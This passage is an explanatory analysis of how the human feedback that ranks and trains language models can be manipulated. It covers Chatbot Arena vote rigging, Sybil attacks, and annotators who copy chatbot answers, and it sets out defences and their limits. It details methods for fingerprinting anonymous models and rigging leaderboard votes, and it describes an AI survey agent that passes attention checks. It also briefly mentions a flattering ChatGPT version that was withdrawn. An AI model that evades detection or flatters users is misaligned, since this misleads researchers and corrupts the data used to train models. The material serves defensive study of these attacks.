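Treating biased labels as unbiased can be much worse. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which simple pooling leads to losses of about ω√K, up to a maximum of about K. In the example, losses would total 10,000, or one on practically every attempt. Their own method avoids this by weighting comparisons differently, as Ni and Lai do, but it does not protect against a source that always lies. If an ideal judge would prefer one result 90% of the time and a troll does so 10% of the time, the troll is off by 0.8 on each attempt and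 ω reaches 8,000, which makes the method's guarantee almost worthless.

### Exaggeration and the median

Exaggeration works when the agent averages everyone's answers, as with the office worker who asks for 80°F to get 70°F. Suppose five people rate how formal a chatbot should be, and their honest views are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The mean and the median (the middle value) are both 4. If the last person reports 16 instead of 6, the mean rises to 6, which is what that person wanted, but the median stays at 4.

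The last person can't gain from any other false report either. Any number above 4 leaves the median where it is, and a number below 4 moves it down, further from 6. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call a method strategyproof if contributors can't do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. They credit a 1980 paper by the economist Hervé Moulin with the result that the median is strategyproof under certain conditions.

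The median also limits what outright trolls can do. If the two people with the lowest views report 100, the median rises to 6, still within the range of the honest views. The median can leave that range only if at least half the reports are false.

The median's drawback is that it ignores how far away the other views are. If three people want 0 and two want 10, the median is 0 and the mean is 4. If each person's dissatisfaction is the square of the distance between the result and their wish, the total is 200 at the median and 120 at the mean. Using the median to protect against exaggeration therefore makes total dissatisfaction two thirds higher here.

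Preference tuning is harder to protect than a single number, because a reply has many features and people express their wishes only through comparisons. Kleine Buening and colleagues showed that two existing methods for combining different people's preferences are not strategyproof. For one method, they constructed a case in which a single person ruins the result for everyone. This person, who disagrees strongly with the rest, gains control by pretending to care a great deal about a feature that matters to nobody.

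They also proved that, without further assumptions, every strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit in the worst case, where k is the number of contributors. With ten contributors, that is a tenth. The proof uses a classic theorem that a strategyproof voting rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Following one voter fails when everyone else disagrees with that voter, and choosing between two options fails when nobody likes either.

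To avoid this result, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the agent can adjust each feature of its behaviour independently. This assumption would fail if, for example, more detailed replies were always longer. Their method uses each person's comparisons to estimate how much that person values each feature, then takes the median for each feature. Because these estimates are uncertain, it calculates a range of plausible medians and chooses the policy that does best in the worst case within that range.

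Lying can still pay a little, because errors in the estimates can shift the median. The possible gain shrinks with √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per person, so four times as many comparisons halve it. The loss compared with the best policy is at most of the order of

√(d/k) + k √(d/n)

if each person's comparisons cover the relevant kinds of behaviour well enough. The first term comes from using the median instead of the mean, and it shrinks as more people take part. The second comes from the uncertain estimates, and it grows with the number of people unless each of them also makes many more comparisons. With 100 people and four features, and constants left out, the first term is 0.2. To bring the second down to 0.2 as well, each person would have to make a million comparisons. The true requirement may be lower, since this is only an upper limit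 on the loss. The method also needs a separate record for every contributor, and anyone with several accounts would count several times in the median.

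## Chatbot Arena: anonymous votes that rank and train language models

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks language models by asking visitors which of two answers they prefer. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and now belongs to a company called Arena. The people who run it do not know most of the voters. Developers use the votes, and the conversations in which they were cast, to train and select their models, so false votes could affect how models behave as well as where they rank.

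### How votes become scores

A visitor types a question and gets answers from two models, drawn at random and shown without names. The visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie, and then sees which models wrote them. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count towards the ranking, which keeps people from voting for a favourite brand. Voters had little need to identify themselves either, and the operators were still adding a log-in in January 2025.

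The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula, on the scale used for chess ratings. A lead of 100 points gives a 64% chance of winning a vote, and a lead of 10 points gives 51%. Neighbours in the ranking are often only a few points apart, so chance can affect their order. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a model's score still has a standard error of about 6 points.

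### How the votes reach the models

Developers can learn from the data behind the ranking, although the ranking itself doesn't change any model. Some of the data is public, including a collection of 100,000 comparisons. *Arena incentives degrade ecological validity*, a note from the investment research firm Sacra, mentions a public contest to predict which answers people would prefer. A developer can use a reward model that makes such predictions to tune a language model towards answers that Arena voters like.

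Developers also get data privately, since a company that serves its own model sees every prompt the Arena sends to it. The operators also share conversations from tests of unreleased models to help developers improve them, under the April 2026 version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined how evenly this data is spread, using two million comparisons and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena. They estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. The data is useful partly because prompts recur. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

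Arena replied that the study put open models at 8.8% of the total when the true figure was 40.9%. Most of the gap comes from different definitions of "open". Singh and colleagues give 8.9% for fully open-source models and another 29.7% for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model but not everything needed to rebuild it. Together these make 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

To test how useful the data is for training, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on mixtures containing different amounts of Arena data. GPT-4o then compared each copy's answers to 500 hard Arena prompts with those of one of Meta's small Llama models.

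| Arena data in the training mixture | Comparisons won on Arena prompts | Score on a general-knowledge exam |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The copies got much better at Arena prompts without getting better at the exam. Arena points out that a language model did the judging, so the experiment doesn't measure a gain among human voters. Singh and colleagues anticipated this objection, noting that the 500-prompt test ranks models almost exactly as the Arena does. But a test can rank ordinary models correctly and still overrate a model trained on very similar prompts. The copies also learned by imitating answers, so the result seems to show the value of the conversations more than that of the votes.

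In April 2025 Meta went further and entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for the Arena's voters. The Arena's operators wrote, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They released more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons for inspection and added the downloadable version to the Arena.

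The operators don't object to such tuning in general, and The Decoder quotes them as calling it "a positive thing" if testing and data help models suit millions of people. That is reasonable as long as people vote for what is good for them, but that same month OpenAI had to withdraw a flattering version of ChatGPT that its users had seemed to like. Arena voters also aren't a cross-section of the public. In one sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer.

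### Testing many versions and publishing one

Votes can also shape a model even if it is never trained on them. A developer can enter several versions under codenames and release the one voters prefer. Singh and colleagues found 27 unreleased Meta models in the Arena shortly before the company released Llama 4, and ten from Google over three months, but none from academic laboratories. Arena replies that its policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024 and that any developer may test as many versions as the system can handle.

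The highest of many scores is partly luck. As a test, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The operators correctly say that the identical copies' scores are within the margin of error, about 20 points either way, but a developer who publishes only the highest score exploits this random error.

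The two sides disagree about the size of the advantage. With a standard error of 6 points, the best of 50 identical copies would score about 14 points too high on average. The operators estimate that the advantage is about 11 points after 50 tests and shrinks to nothing as new votes come in. Singh and colleagues report far larger gains from a simulation, but their figures conflict. They give about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another. The operators note that the simulated gain depends on how much the versions differ in quality, which the researchers chose arbitrarily.

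Luck therefore probably accounts for 10 or 20 points, and only temporarily. If the versions really differ, the winner keeps its lead because voters prefer it. A large company's lasting advantage is that it can try 27 versions on real people, while a small laboratory tries one.

Singh and colleagues asked the operators to publish every score and to cap the number of private tests, for example at three per developer at a time. Arena's 2026 policy does neither. Developers may still test several versions and withdraw them, but the score of a model tested before release remains "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. The operators also keep a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found 205 models that had almost stopped appearing, although only 47 were officially retired. Because the questions change over time, a model that stopped appearing before coding questions became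 common keeps a score based on the old mixture, and that score still affects the scores of the models it was compared with.

### How many false votes move a model

Hiding the models' names also makes it harder for cheats to vote for a favourite, but two groups of researchers showed that this protection is weak. In simulations based on about 1.7 million real votes, both groups first worked out which model had written an answer and then voted accordingly. The simulations did not affect the actual ranking.

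In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang and colleagues (2025) used simple statistics about wording to tell a chosen model's answers from those of other models more than 95% of the time. They then simulated an attacker who votes only when the chosen model seems to be present. The attacker has to submit many more prompts than votes, because the chosen model rarely comes up.

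| Change in rank | Votes | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Moving a model up or down one place within the top five took fewer than 1,000 votes in six of the eight possible cases, and 1,236 and 3,125 votes in the other two. Models near the bottom were easier to move because fewer people had voted on them.

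An attacker can raise a model's rank by voting in contests between other models. If Y ranks just above X, a vote for Z over Y lowers Y's score and helps X. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, used this to make every vote help their chosen model. With 20,000 simulated votes, they raised a model by about ten places on average, compared with four when they voted only in contests that involved it. Smaller rises took only hundreds of votes. Even when the model never appeared in the new contests, it rose five or six places.

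These figures are for an attacker who always knows which models are competing. In a more realistic simulation with 25 models, Min and colleagues' program identified the right model about 79% of the time, and the target model rose three to five places on average. But the simulated ranking used only about 23,000 votes, so it was easier to change than the real one.

Honest votes cast during the attack gave little protection. Adding up to 100,000 of them reduced the attack's gain in rank by about one place. This isn't a strong test of dilution, because the simulation already contained about 1.5 million honest votes. The false votes made up little more than 1% of the total, but they worked because neighbouring models had such close scores.

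### Raising the cost of an attack

Huang and colleagues worked with the Arena's developers on defences, and express their effect as a price:

cost = (number of accounts × price per account) + (number of actions × price per action) + cost of recognising the model

Without defences, an attacker needs only one account, and each prompt or vote is almost free, so the whole attack costs about $440, the price of learning to recognise the model. Chatbot Arena already had bot detection and limits on use, so this figure is a lower bound, not an estimate of what attacking the site would cost.

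Requiring a log-in tied to an email address or phone number makes each account cost an attacker more, and limiting each account's activity means the attacker needs more accounts. At 100 prompts per account, moving a model from fifth to first would take 2,060 accounts. CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to stop bots, add a cost to every action. Refusing to count repeated prompts could add more, because the attacker would have to learn to recognise the model's answers to each new prompt. That would cost about $2.20 per prompt, or about $450,000 for 206,000 prompts. This defence fails against a developer who can recognise its own model's text in some other way.

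The operators can also look for unusual voting patterns. A test that compared each person's votes with typical ones caught crude attackers, but missed those who voted in line with the public ranking whenever their chosen model was absent. Huang and colleagues could also catch these attackers if the site published slightly inaccurate scores, since attackers who relied on those scores would stand out. But the public ranking would then be less accurate for everyone else.

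Min and colleagues tried discarding surprising votes. Under their strictest rule, the site ignored any vote against a model that had more than a 70% chance of winning. Their best attacks still raised a model six or seven places, down from nine or ten. The rule also discards honest votes. If one model beats another 75% of the time, the site would ignore the quarter of honest votes that go against it.

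The Arena's operators said in a note in Huang and colleagues' paper that they knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking. People now have more reason to try, because they can bet on it. Castle, a company that blogs about bots, points out that bettors can profit from manipulating a public ranking even if they have no connection to what it ranks. In June 2026, Struct, a site that displays betting markets, listed a bet on whether Anthropic's next Claude Mythos model would enter the Arena with at least 1,530 points. People had traded $77,500 on it.

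### The Arena in 2026

The operators now sell evaluations to customers that include the companies whose models they rank. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that this service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June. HedgeCo's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) puts the company's value at $3.1 billion in October and describes a move from preference votes towards tests of factual accuracy and of models working as agents. Such tests depend less on voters' preferences. Selling to the companies it ranks gives Arena a conflict of interest, although its published data and code let outsiders check part of the ranking.

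Arena still invites people in its *FAQ* to submit as many prompts and votes as they like. Its April 2026 policy covers private testing, sampling and data sharing, but not rigged votes. An older policy described defences against vote rigging, and the operators may have good reason not to publish the details of current defences.

### One person, many accounts

Limits on each account protect a vote only if it is hard for one person to open many accounts. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed how difficult it is to ensure this. Douceur considered peer-to-peer networks, in which computers store data for one another without a central manager. Such networks keep several copies in case some computers are faulty or hostile, but the copies give no protection if one person secretly controls all the computers that hold them.

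If no authority vouches for anyone, a network can test newcomers only with tasks that use up their resources, such as a hard calculation. Someone with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest member can pass ten tests at once and gain ten identities. If the tests happen at different times, a single computer can pass one after another and gain any number of identities. Having members vouch for newcomers isn't enough either, since a group of false identities can vouch for more. Douceur concludes that without a central authority such attacks are always possible, except under unrealistic assumptions about how equal people's resources are and how well they coordinate.

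This undermines any guarantee that assumes a certain share of contributors are honest. If honest people have a reliability of 0.7, trolls need about 29% of the accounts to reverse a majority vote. When 1,000 honest people vote, a single troll can reach that share by opening just over 400 accounts. An operator who knows that 71% of accounts are honest therefore knows almost nothing about how many people are attacking.

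The problem also affects systems that recommend products based on other people's ratings. Van Roy and Yan describe how a vendor can use many identities to praise its own product and criticize its competitors'. They also recall an incident in which someone manipulated Amazon's recommendations so that the site offered readers of an evangelist's spiritual guide a sex manual for gay men.

A trusted authority could eliminate Sybil attacks by giving each person exactly one identity. But *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offers no way to ensure that nobody gets two. In practice, the authority must check people manually or in person, which can be slow and expensive, and must also find and cancel lost and stolen identities.

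### Making accounts earn their influence

Instead of counting people, an operator can make new accounts nearly powerless. Resnick and Sami did this in 2007 with the influence limiter, a method for recommender systems. Each account starts with a little credit and can sway a prediction only in proportion to its credit. If β is the account's credit, capped at 1, the system updates its prediction like this:

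new prediction = (1 − β) × old prediction + β × prediction the account's rating supports

Once the system learns whether the user liked the item, it settles up:

new credit = old credit + β × (error of the old prediction − error of the supported prediction)

Suppose the system gives a film a 50% chance of pleasing a user, and an account with a credit of 0.01 supports a prediction of 90%. The system's prediction rises only to 50.4%. If the user likes the film, the squared error is 0.25 for the 50% prediction and 0.01 for the 90% prediction, so the account gains 0.01 × 0.24 and its credit rises to 0.0124. If the user dislikes the film, the errors are 0.25 and 0.81, and the credit falls to 0.0044.

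Any harm an account does reduces its credit, which can't fall below zero. Its total harm therefore can't exceed its starting credit plus the good it has already done. If 10,000 false accounts each start with 0.0001 credits, together they can do no more net harm than one completely wrong prediction.

This protection also limits honest people, because the system gives them little influence at first. In the example, each success multiplies an account's credit by 1.24, so an honest account needs 22 successes to gain full influence if it starts at 0.01, and 43 if it starts at 0.0001. Guarding against 100 times as many false accounts therefore roughly doubles the wait. Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Resnick and Sami proved that any method that withstands n false raters must, in the worst case, discard about log n units of information from each genuine rater, according to a summary by IGERT,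 an American research-training programme.

The influence limiter would be hard to use in the Arena. It needs an outcome to check each rating against, such as whether the user liked the film, but when two models write a poem, a vote can only be checked against other votes. The operator also has to choose the starting credit to suit the number of false accounts it expects, and without identity checks that number has no upper limit. Finally, the guarantee limits only net harm, so a malicious rater can earn credit on many films and use it to lie about one.

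### What anonymity protects

Requiring legal names would make votes easier to count, but it would also change who votes and what they ask. People consult chatbots about illnesses, debts and legal trouble, and they may not do so if their name is attached. An engineer at an AI company may not want their employer to know they preferred a rival's answer. In some countries, a question about politics or religion can endanger the person who asks it. The *FAQ* advises people to leave out sensitive information because the operators share conversations with researchers and developers after removing identifying details. A leak would do more harm if the operators also held everyone's passport number.

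Identity checks also exclude people who lack the right documents or don't trust the organisation that asks for them, which can make the crowd less representative. In the data that Singh and colleagues examined, the share of Arena prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A check that worked well only for Americans and Europeans might reverse some of that growth.

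Requiring people to log in with an email address or social media account is a lighter check. Huang and colleagues observe that most honest people already have one, so logging in is no extra trouble for them, while an attacker has to obtain thousands. They also warn that people may use the Arena differently once they no longer feel anonymous. Other systems use lasting pseudonyms, such as the worker numbers that clients see on paid platforms and the aliases of Community Notes contributors on X.

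Most defences against trolls need only a way to tell people apart and to link each person's votes. Real names are needed only for punishment outside the system, such as a lawsuit or dismissal.

### Proving that someone is one person

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, propose a way to tell people apart without identifying them. A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a real person. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that an applicant is a person who doesn't already have one of its credentials. The applicant's phone then stores a secret code. When the holder opens an account on a website, the phone proves mathematically that it has a valid credential, without showing it, and produces a pseudonym for that site.

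A credential always produces the same pseudonym on the same site, so the site can refuse a second account. It produces a different pseudonym on another site, and the two sites can't match them even if they compare records. The issuer knows who received a credential but can't see where they use it. A site can therefore build up a record of someone's reliability, and a troll with a bad record can't return under a new name, but neither can someone the site bans by mistake.

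The issuer still has to identify people, which creates much of the risk. It could refuse credentials to a minority or create false ones for its own use. If a site accepts several issuers, no single issuer has this power, but a person who gets a credential from each of five issuers may be able to open five accounts. Worldcoin, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, began issuing such credentials in 2023 to people whose irises it had scanned. In March 2024, Spain's data protection agency ordered it to stop collecting data there after complaints that included the scanning of minors.

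A credential also doesn't prove that its holder is honest, or even that the holder is the one using it. If the Arena allowed each credential 50 prompts a day, one person would need more than eleven years to submit the 206,000 prompts that raised a model from fifth to first in Huang and colleagues' simulation. Someone who paid 1,000 people to lend their credentials could submit them in just over four days.

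## Paid annotators: bots, shared accounts and answers written by language models

Companies that want careful judgements usually pay for them. BlenderBot 3x's reward model was more accurate when trained on paid annotations than on users' clicks. But payment also gives people who mean no harm a reason to give bad advice. If a rating task pays 50 cents, someone who does it carefully in six minutes earns $5 an hour. Someone who pastes it into a chatbot and copies the answer in one minute earns $30 an hour, and still earns $20 if the client refuses to pay for a third of the work.

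Such a worker doesn't care which answer wins, so an operator can deter them by making careless work unprofitable. That would not stop trolls, and paid crowds contain some. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, quotes a contractor for several AI companies who either chose replies at random or picked the worst one, to sabotage the training. If that person did each half the time, their reliability on pairs of replies would be 25%. In the other cases in this section, the motive is mostly money.

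### From an open marketplace to hired experts

The GEAR researchers found their robots' advisers on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace that Amazon launched in late 2005. Clients, known as requesters, posted small tasks that any approved worker could take. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, writes that more than 500,000 workers had signed up. In August 2026 Amazon announced that it would close the site on 30 September, as Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years*.

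AI companies now get much of their annotation through vendors, which recruit the workers and assign them to projects. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) names Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1, which supply programmers, lawyers, bankers and journalists to companies such as OpenAI and Meta. Some rates exceed $150 an hour, but the work is precarious.

Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, describes one such job from leaked documents. Hundreds of OpenAI contractors read real conversations with ChatGPT. For each task, a contractor reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques several possible replies. Other contractors review the ratings. Part of the aim is to make ChatGPT less flattering. According to an internal document that Cox obtained, more than ten thousand contractors work on some OpenAI projects.

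### Three checks and how they fail

Operators usually combine gold questions, repeated labelling and qualification tests.

Suppose a client requires eight correct answers out of ten yes-or-no gold questions. Someone who guesses passes about 5% of the time. An honest worker with a reliability of 0.8 passes 68% of the time, so the client would reject nearly a third of such workers. Someone who copies from a language model that is right 90% of the time passes more often than the honest worker, 93% of the time, because the check measures whether answers are correct.

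Gold questions are also an expensive way to motivate people. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, observe that a client would have to check so many answers that the method becomes very wasteful. Suppose the client checks one answer in ten and withholds the pay for that task if the answer is wrong, and that taking care raises a worker's accuracy from 50% to 80%. Care then raises the worker's expected pay by 0.1 × 0.3, or 3% of the pay for the task. If the extra care takes five cents' worth of time, the task must pay at least $1.67 to make it worthwhile. The client could instead ban workers for a single wrong answer, but that would soon remove honest workers, who also make mistakes.

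Repeated labelling means asking several people the same question. Three honest workers who are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority 90% of the time if their errors are independent. If two of them paste the question into the same language model, and the model is also right 80% of the time, its answer always has the majority. Accuracy then falls to 80%, the same as asking one worker, although the client pays for three. The labels also look more reliable, because all three agree 68% of the time instead of 52%.

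A qualification test given before the work starts can show what someone is able to do, but Dasgupta and Ghosh point out that it doesn't guarantee the same effort afterwards. They credit the observation to David Evans of the online education company Udacity, who was thinking of students grading each other's homework. A worker can also have a language model take the test, or pass it honestly and then let somebody else use the account.

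### How many answers come from language models

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) gave an early estimate of how many crowd workers use language models, in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. They repeated an older Mechanical Turk task in which workers summarised the abstracts of research papers. They used keystroke records and a classifier for machine-written text to estimate that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. Summarising is well suited to chatbots, and the researchers say it is unclear how far the figure applies to other tasks.

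Those workers still had to do some copying and pasting. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that completes a whole survey by itself. One part reads the page and enters the answers. The other, a language model, answers as a person with a given age, income, education and home state, and keeps a record of its earlier answers so that later ones are consistent with them. The program pauses as if reading, moves the mouse and types letter by letter, with mistakes and corrections.

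Survey researchers use attention checks, which are questions that people get wrong only if they don't read them properly. Westwood's program passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials. When one question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, it typed 17 every time. It also adjusted its answers to fit its role. It got 95.5% of US state capitals right when playing someone with a postgraduate degree and 30% when playing someone who had not finished high school.

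Westwood concluded that a coherent answer no longer shows that a person wrote it. That seems right, but it doesn't establish how many such programs are in use. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that completing one survey is much easier than keeping up an account on a platform that checks devices and compares behaviour over time. They also want researchers to distinguish a person who gets help with an answer from a program that runs unattended. One of the five authors works for the survey platform Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction is still useful.

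Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, have since measured the problem on seven platforms. They first gave twelve detection tests to 211 people in person, to find out which tests humans fail. Five tests often caught AI agents and rarely flagged humans. One looked for unnatural typing, and another set tasks that are easy for a language model but hard for a person. Two hid instructions in transparent text that programs can read but people can't see, and the fifth was Google's reCAPTCHA. The table shows how many respondents failed at least one of these five.

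| Respondents | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% |

The samples were small, between 76 and 205 people per platform, and the figure for Prolific did not differ significantly from that for people tested in person. If the tests wrongly flag 2.4% of humans everywhere, about two in five of the people they flagged on Prolific were honest, compared with roughly one in thirty on Mechanical Turk.

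The suspicious answers also changed the results. When respondents rated how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys, the average was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 among people tested in person. The Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22 after Zhang and colleagues removed everyone who had failed a test. A reward model trained on the unfiltered answers would have overestimated how ethical people consider this use of AI.

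Six agents that outside experts had built without seeing the survey all failed to escape detection. Commercial agents running unattended on an extended version of Westwood's prompt also failed, though this was not quite a test of Westwood's own program, which had special software for imitating a typist. With a person assisting, one commercial agent, ChatGPT Atlas, escaped detection in a third of its runs, but the survey's design may have made this easier. Another agent, whose designer knew every test and could practise on the survey, was never caught. It took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1.

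That price deters the use of agents in low-paid surveys much more than in expert annotation. At $150 an hour, 22.5 minutes of work pays about $56, so an agent costing $6.23 would be very profitable. To run unattended, though, the agent would probably still need a designer who knew the tests in advance.

People who get help from a chatbot are harder to detect, and Zhang and colleagues say their tests may miss them. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot study in which 45% of Prolific participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. Some may have had innocent reasons, such as looking up a word, but the gap between 45% and 6% suggests that far more people use AI to help with their answers than have it do the whole task.

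The same thing happens among OpenAI's contractors. One told Cox that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands, though this is only an impression. Reviewers look for repeated words, punctuation typical of AI and work finished too quickly. Their instructions forbid them to use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable, or to tell contractors what made them suspicious. The results of Zhang and colleagues support that secrecy, since their tests caught every agent that outside experts built without knowing the tests, but never caught the one built with full knowledge of them. Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources, said that it removes people from a project as soon as it confirms that they used AI.

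If an annotator copies a correct factual label from a language model, the client has mainly overpaid, since it could have asked the model itself. But when the task is to judge whether a reply is kind or helpful, the client wanted to buy a human reaction. A chatbot tuned on copied judgements learns the preferences of the model that produced them, including any bias towards flattery.

### Spam and rented accounts

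In June 2025 the magazine *Inc.* reported on a project in which the vendor Scale AI supplied expert annotators to Google. According to Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, internal documents from March 2023 to April 2024 described contributors who wrote gibberish, false information and reasoning generated by GPT. A former manager said that nobody checked whether people had the degrees the work required, and that one team received 800 spammers at once. Some people Scale AI had banned came back by using a VPN, which hides a user's location.

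Supervisors were told to look for AI text with a detection tool, a kind of software that OpenAI's reviewers may not use. Scale AI also tried excluding whole countries, among them Kenya, Pakistan, Egypt and Venezuela, which shuts out honest people along with spammers. A spokesperson said the article was full of inaccuracies and that the company had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before delivery. The documents are good evidence that spam reached Scale AI, but they don't show how much of it reached Google or whether it affected a model.

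Some annotators work through accounts they didn't open. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes an undercover investigation of the trade in accounts on Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI. Outlier asks for an identity document, tax details and a local phone number. Its pay depends on the country, so a worker in Kenya can earn more through a Spanish or Canadian account. The worker connects through a residential proxy, which makes the traffic appear to come from a private home in the account's country and is harder to detect than a VPN.

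A reporter posing as an account owner in Romania offered workers 40% of the earnings. Six people in Kenya were interested, and one said that an owner in Canada was already paying him 50%. If an account earned $35 an hour, the rate one seller advertised, a 40% share would give the worker $14 an hour and leave $21 for the owner, who does none of the work. Another trader claimed to prepare ten accounts a day. Such claims are hard to check, and some of the trade is fraud. A reporter paid $100 for an account and never received it. Outlier responded that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it investigates and deactivates suspicious accounts.

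A researcher named Litman found that people were also buying and selling Mechanical Turk worker identification numbers on Facebook, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. Litman concluded that apparent bots are often people abroad who know little English and want to earn money.

Someone who rents an account may be good at the job. One of the Kenyan workers told AlgorithmWatch that accounts get suspended for poor work, so renters have a reason to take care. But the account's record no longer describes one person. If someone with a reliability of 0.9 shares an account equally with someone who guesses, the operator sees a reliability of 0.7, which is wrong for both. If the owner builds up a good record and then hands the account over, the operator trusts the renter because of the owner's work. A lab studying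 Spanish users' preferences may also be learning the preferences of people in Nairobi. Proof of personhood would not prevent such rentals.

### A number that led to a name

Fraudsters could hide behind other people's accounts, but honest workers on Mechanical Turk were easier to identify than they thought. Clients saw each worker only as an ID of 14 letters and digits. In March, *Mechanical Turk is not anonymous* (Lease, 2013) reported that this ID could lead to personal information. Amazon used the same ID for the person's other activities on its shopping site (UT Austin News, *Amazon's Online Workforce Not So Anonymous After All*, 2013), so anyone who typed it into a search engine might find the worker's product reviews and wish lists, and often a real name and photograph.

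The number served as a worker's pseudonym in two places. Clients needed it to keep a record of each worker's reliability, but a number used only in the marketplace would have worked equally well. The leak also mattered for research, because universities had approved studies on the understanding that nobody could identify the participants. Amazon's staff told Lease that they were unlikely to break the link and would probably try to educate workers about it instead. Lease and colleagues advised researchers to stop publishing worker numbers with their data.

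### Paying people to agree

A client who has no answer key can pay workers when they agree with each other. The simplest version fails at once, because two people who always answer "good" agree every time without looking at anything. Dasgupta and Ghosh found a way to remove that reward. They pay for agreement on a shared task and subtract the agreement to be expected from the two workers' habits on other tasks:

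reward = A − [ g₁g₂ + (1 − g₁)(1 − g₂) ]

A is 1 if the two workers agree on the shared task and 0 if they don't. g₁ and g₂ are the shares of "good" answers that each worker gives on other tasks, which must be different for each worker. Suppose Ann says "good" 60% of the time and Ben 70%. They would agree by habit alone with probability 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. If they agree on the shared task, each earns 0.46, and if they disagree, each loses 0.54. The client can add 1 to every reward so that no worker has to pay, then multiply the rewards by whatever sum makes the effort worthwhile.

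The table shows average rewards when half of all items really are good.

| The two workers | Agreement on the shared task | Expected from habit | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest, each 80% accurate | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Both always say "good" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both toss coins | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| One honest, one reports the opposite of what they see | 0.32 | 0.50 | −0.18 |
| Both copy the same language model | up to 1 | 0.50 | up to 0.50 |

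Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that if everyone else works hard and tells the truth, no worker can do better by doing otherwise, and that no other stable pattern of behaviour pays more. Two workers who both report the opposite of what they see would also earn 0.18, because agreement doesn't show which side of a crowd is honest. But if there is any chance at all that a task has a trusted rater, honest work is essentially the only stable pattern.

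These guarantees depend on workers making independent observations. Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that people don't know whom they are paired with, so they can't coordinate their answers. That was a reasonable safeguard in 2013, when strangers had no easy way to make the same mistakes on purpose. Now two workers who have never met can paste the same question into the same chatbot and earn nearly three times what they would for honest work, with less effort.

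Copying a language model's answers can earn more than honest work even if the model is less accurate than a careful person. Suppose the model is right 70% of the time and gives every worker the same answer to a given question. A copier earns 0.12 when paired with an honest worker and 0.50 when paired with another copier. An honest worker earns 0.18 when paired with another honest worker and 0.12 when paired with a copier. If a third of the crowd copies, the low end of Veselovsky and colleagues' estimate, copiers average 0.25 and honest workers 0.16. Copying earns more once about 14% of the other workers do it, even before counting the time it saves. A few trusted raters wouldn't reverse this, because in a crowd where everyone else copies, a worker would have to be paired with a trusted rater more than 86% of the time for honest work to earn more.

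In practice, people use different chatbots, and the same chatbot may answer differently on different days. If two copies match 90% of the time, the reward drops to 0.40, which is still more than double the reward for answering honestly.

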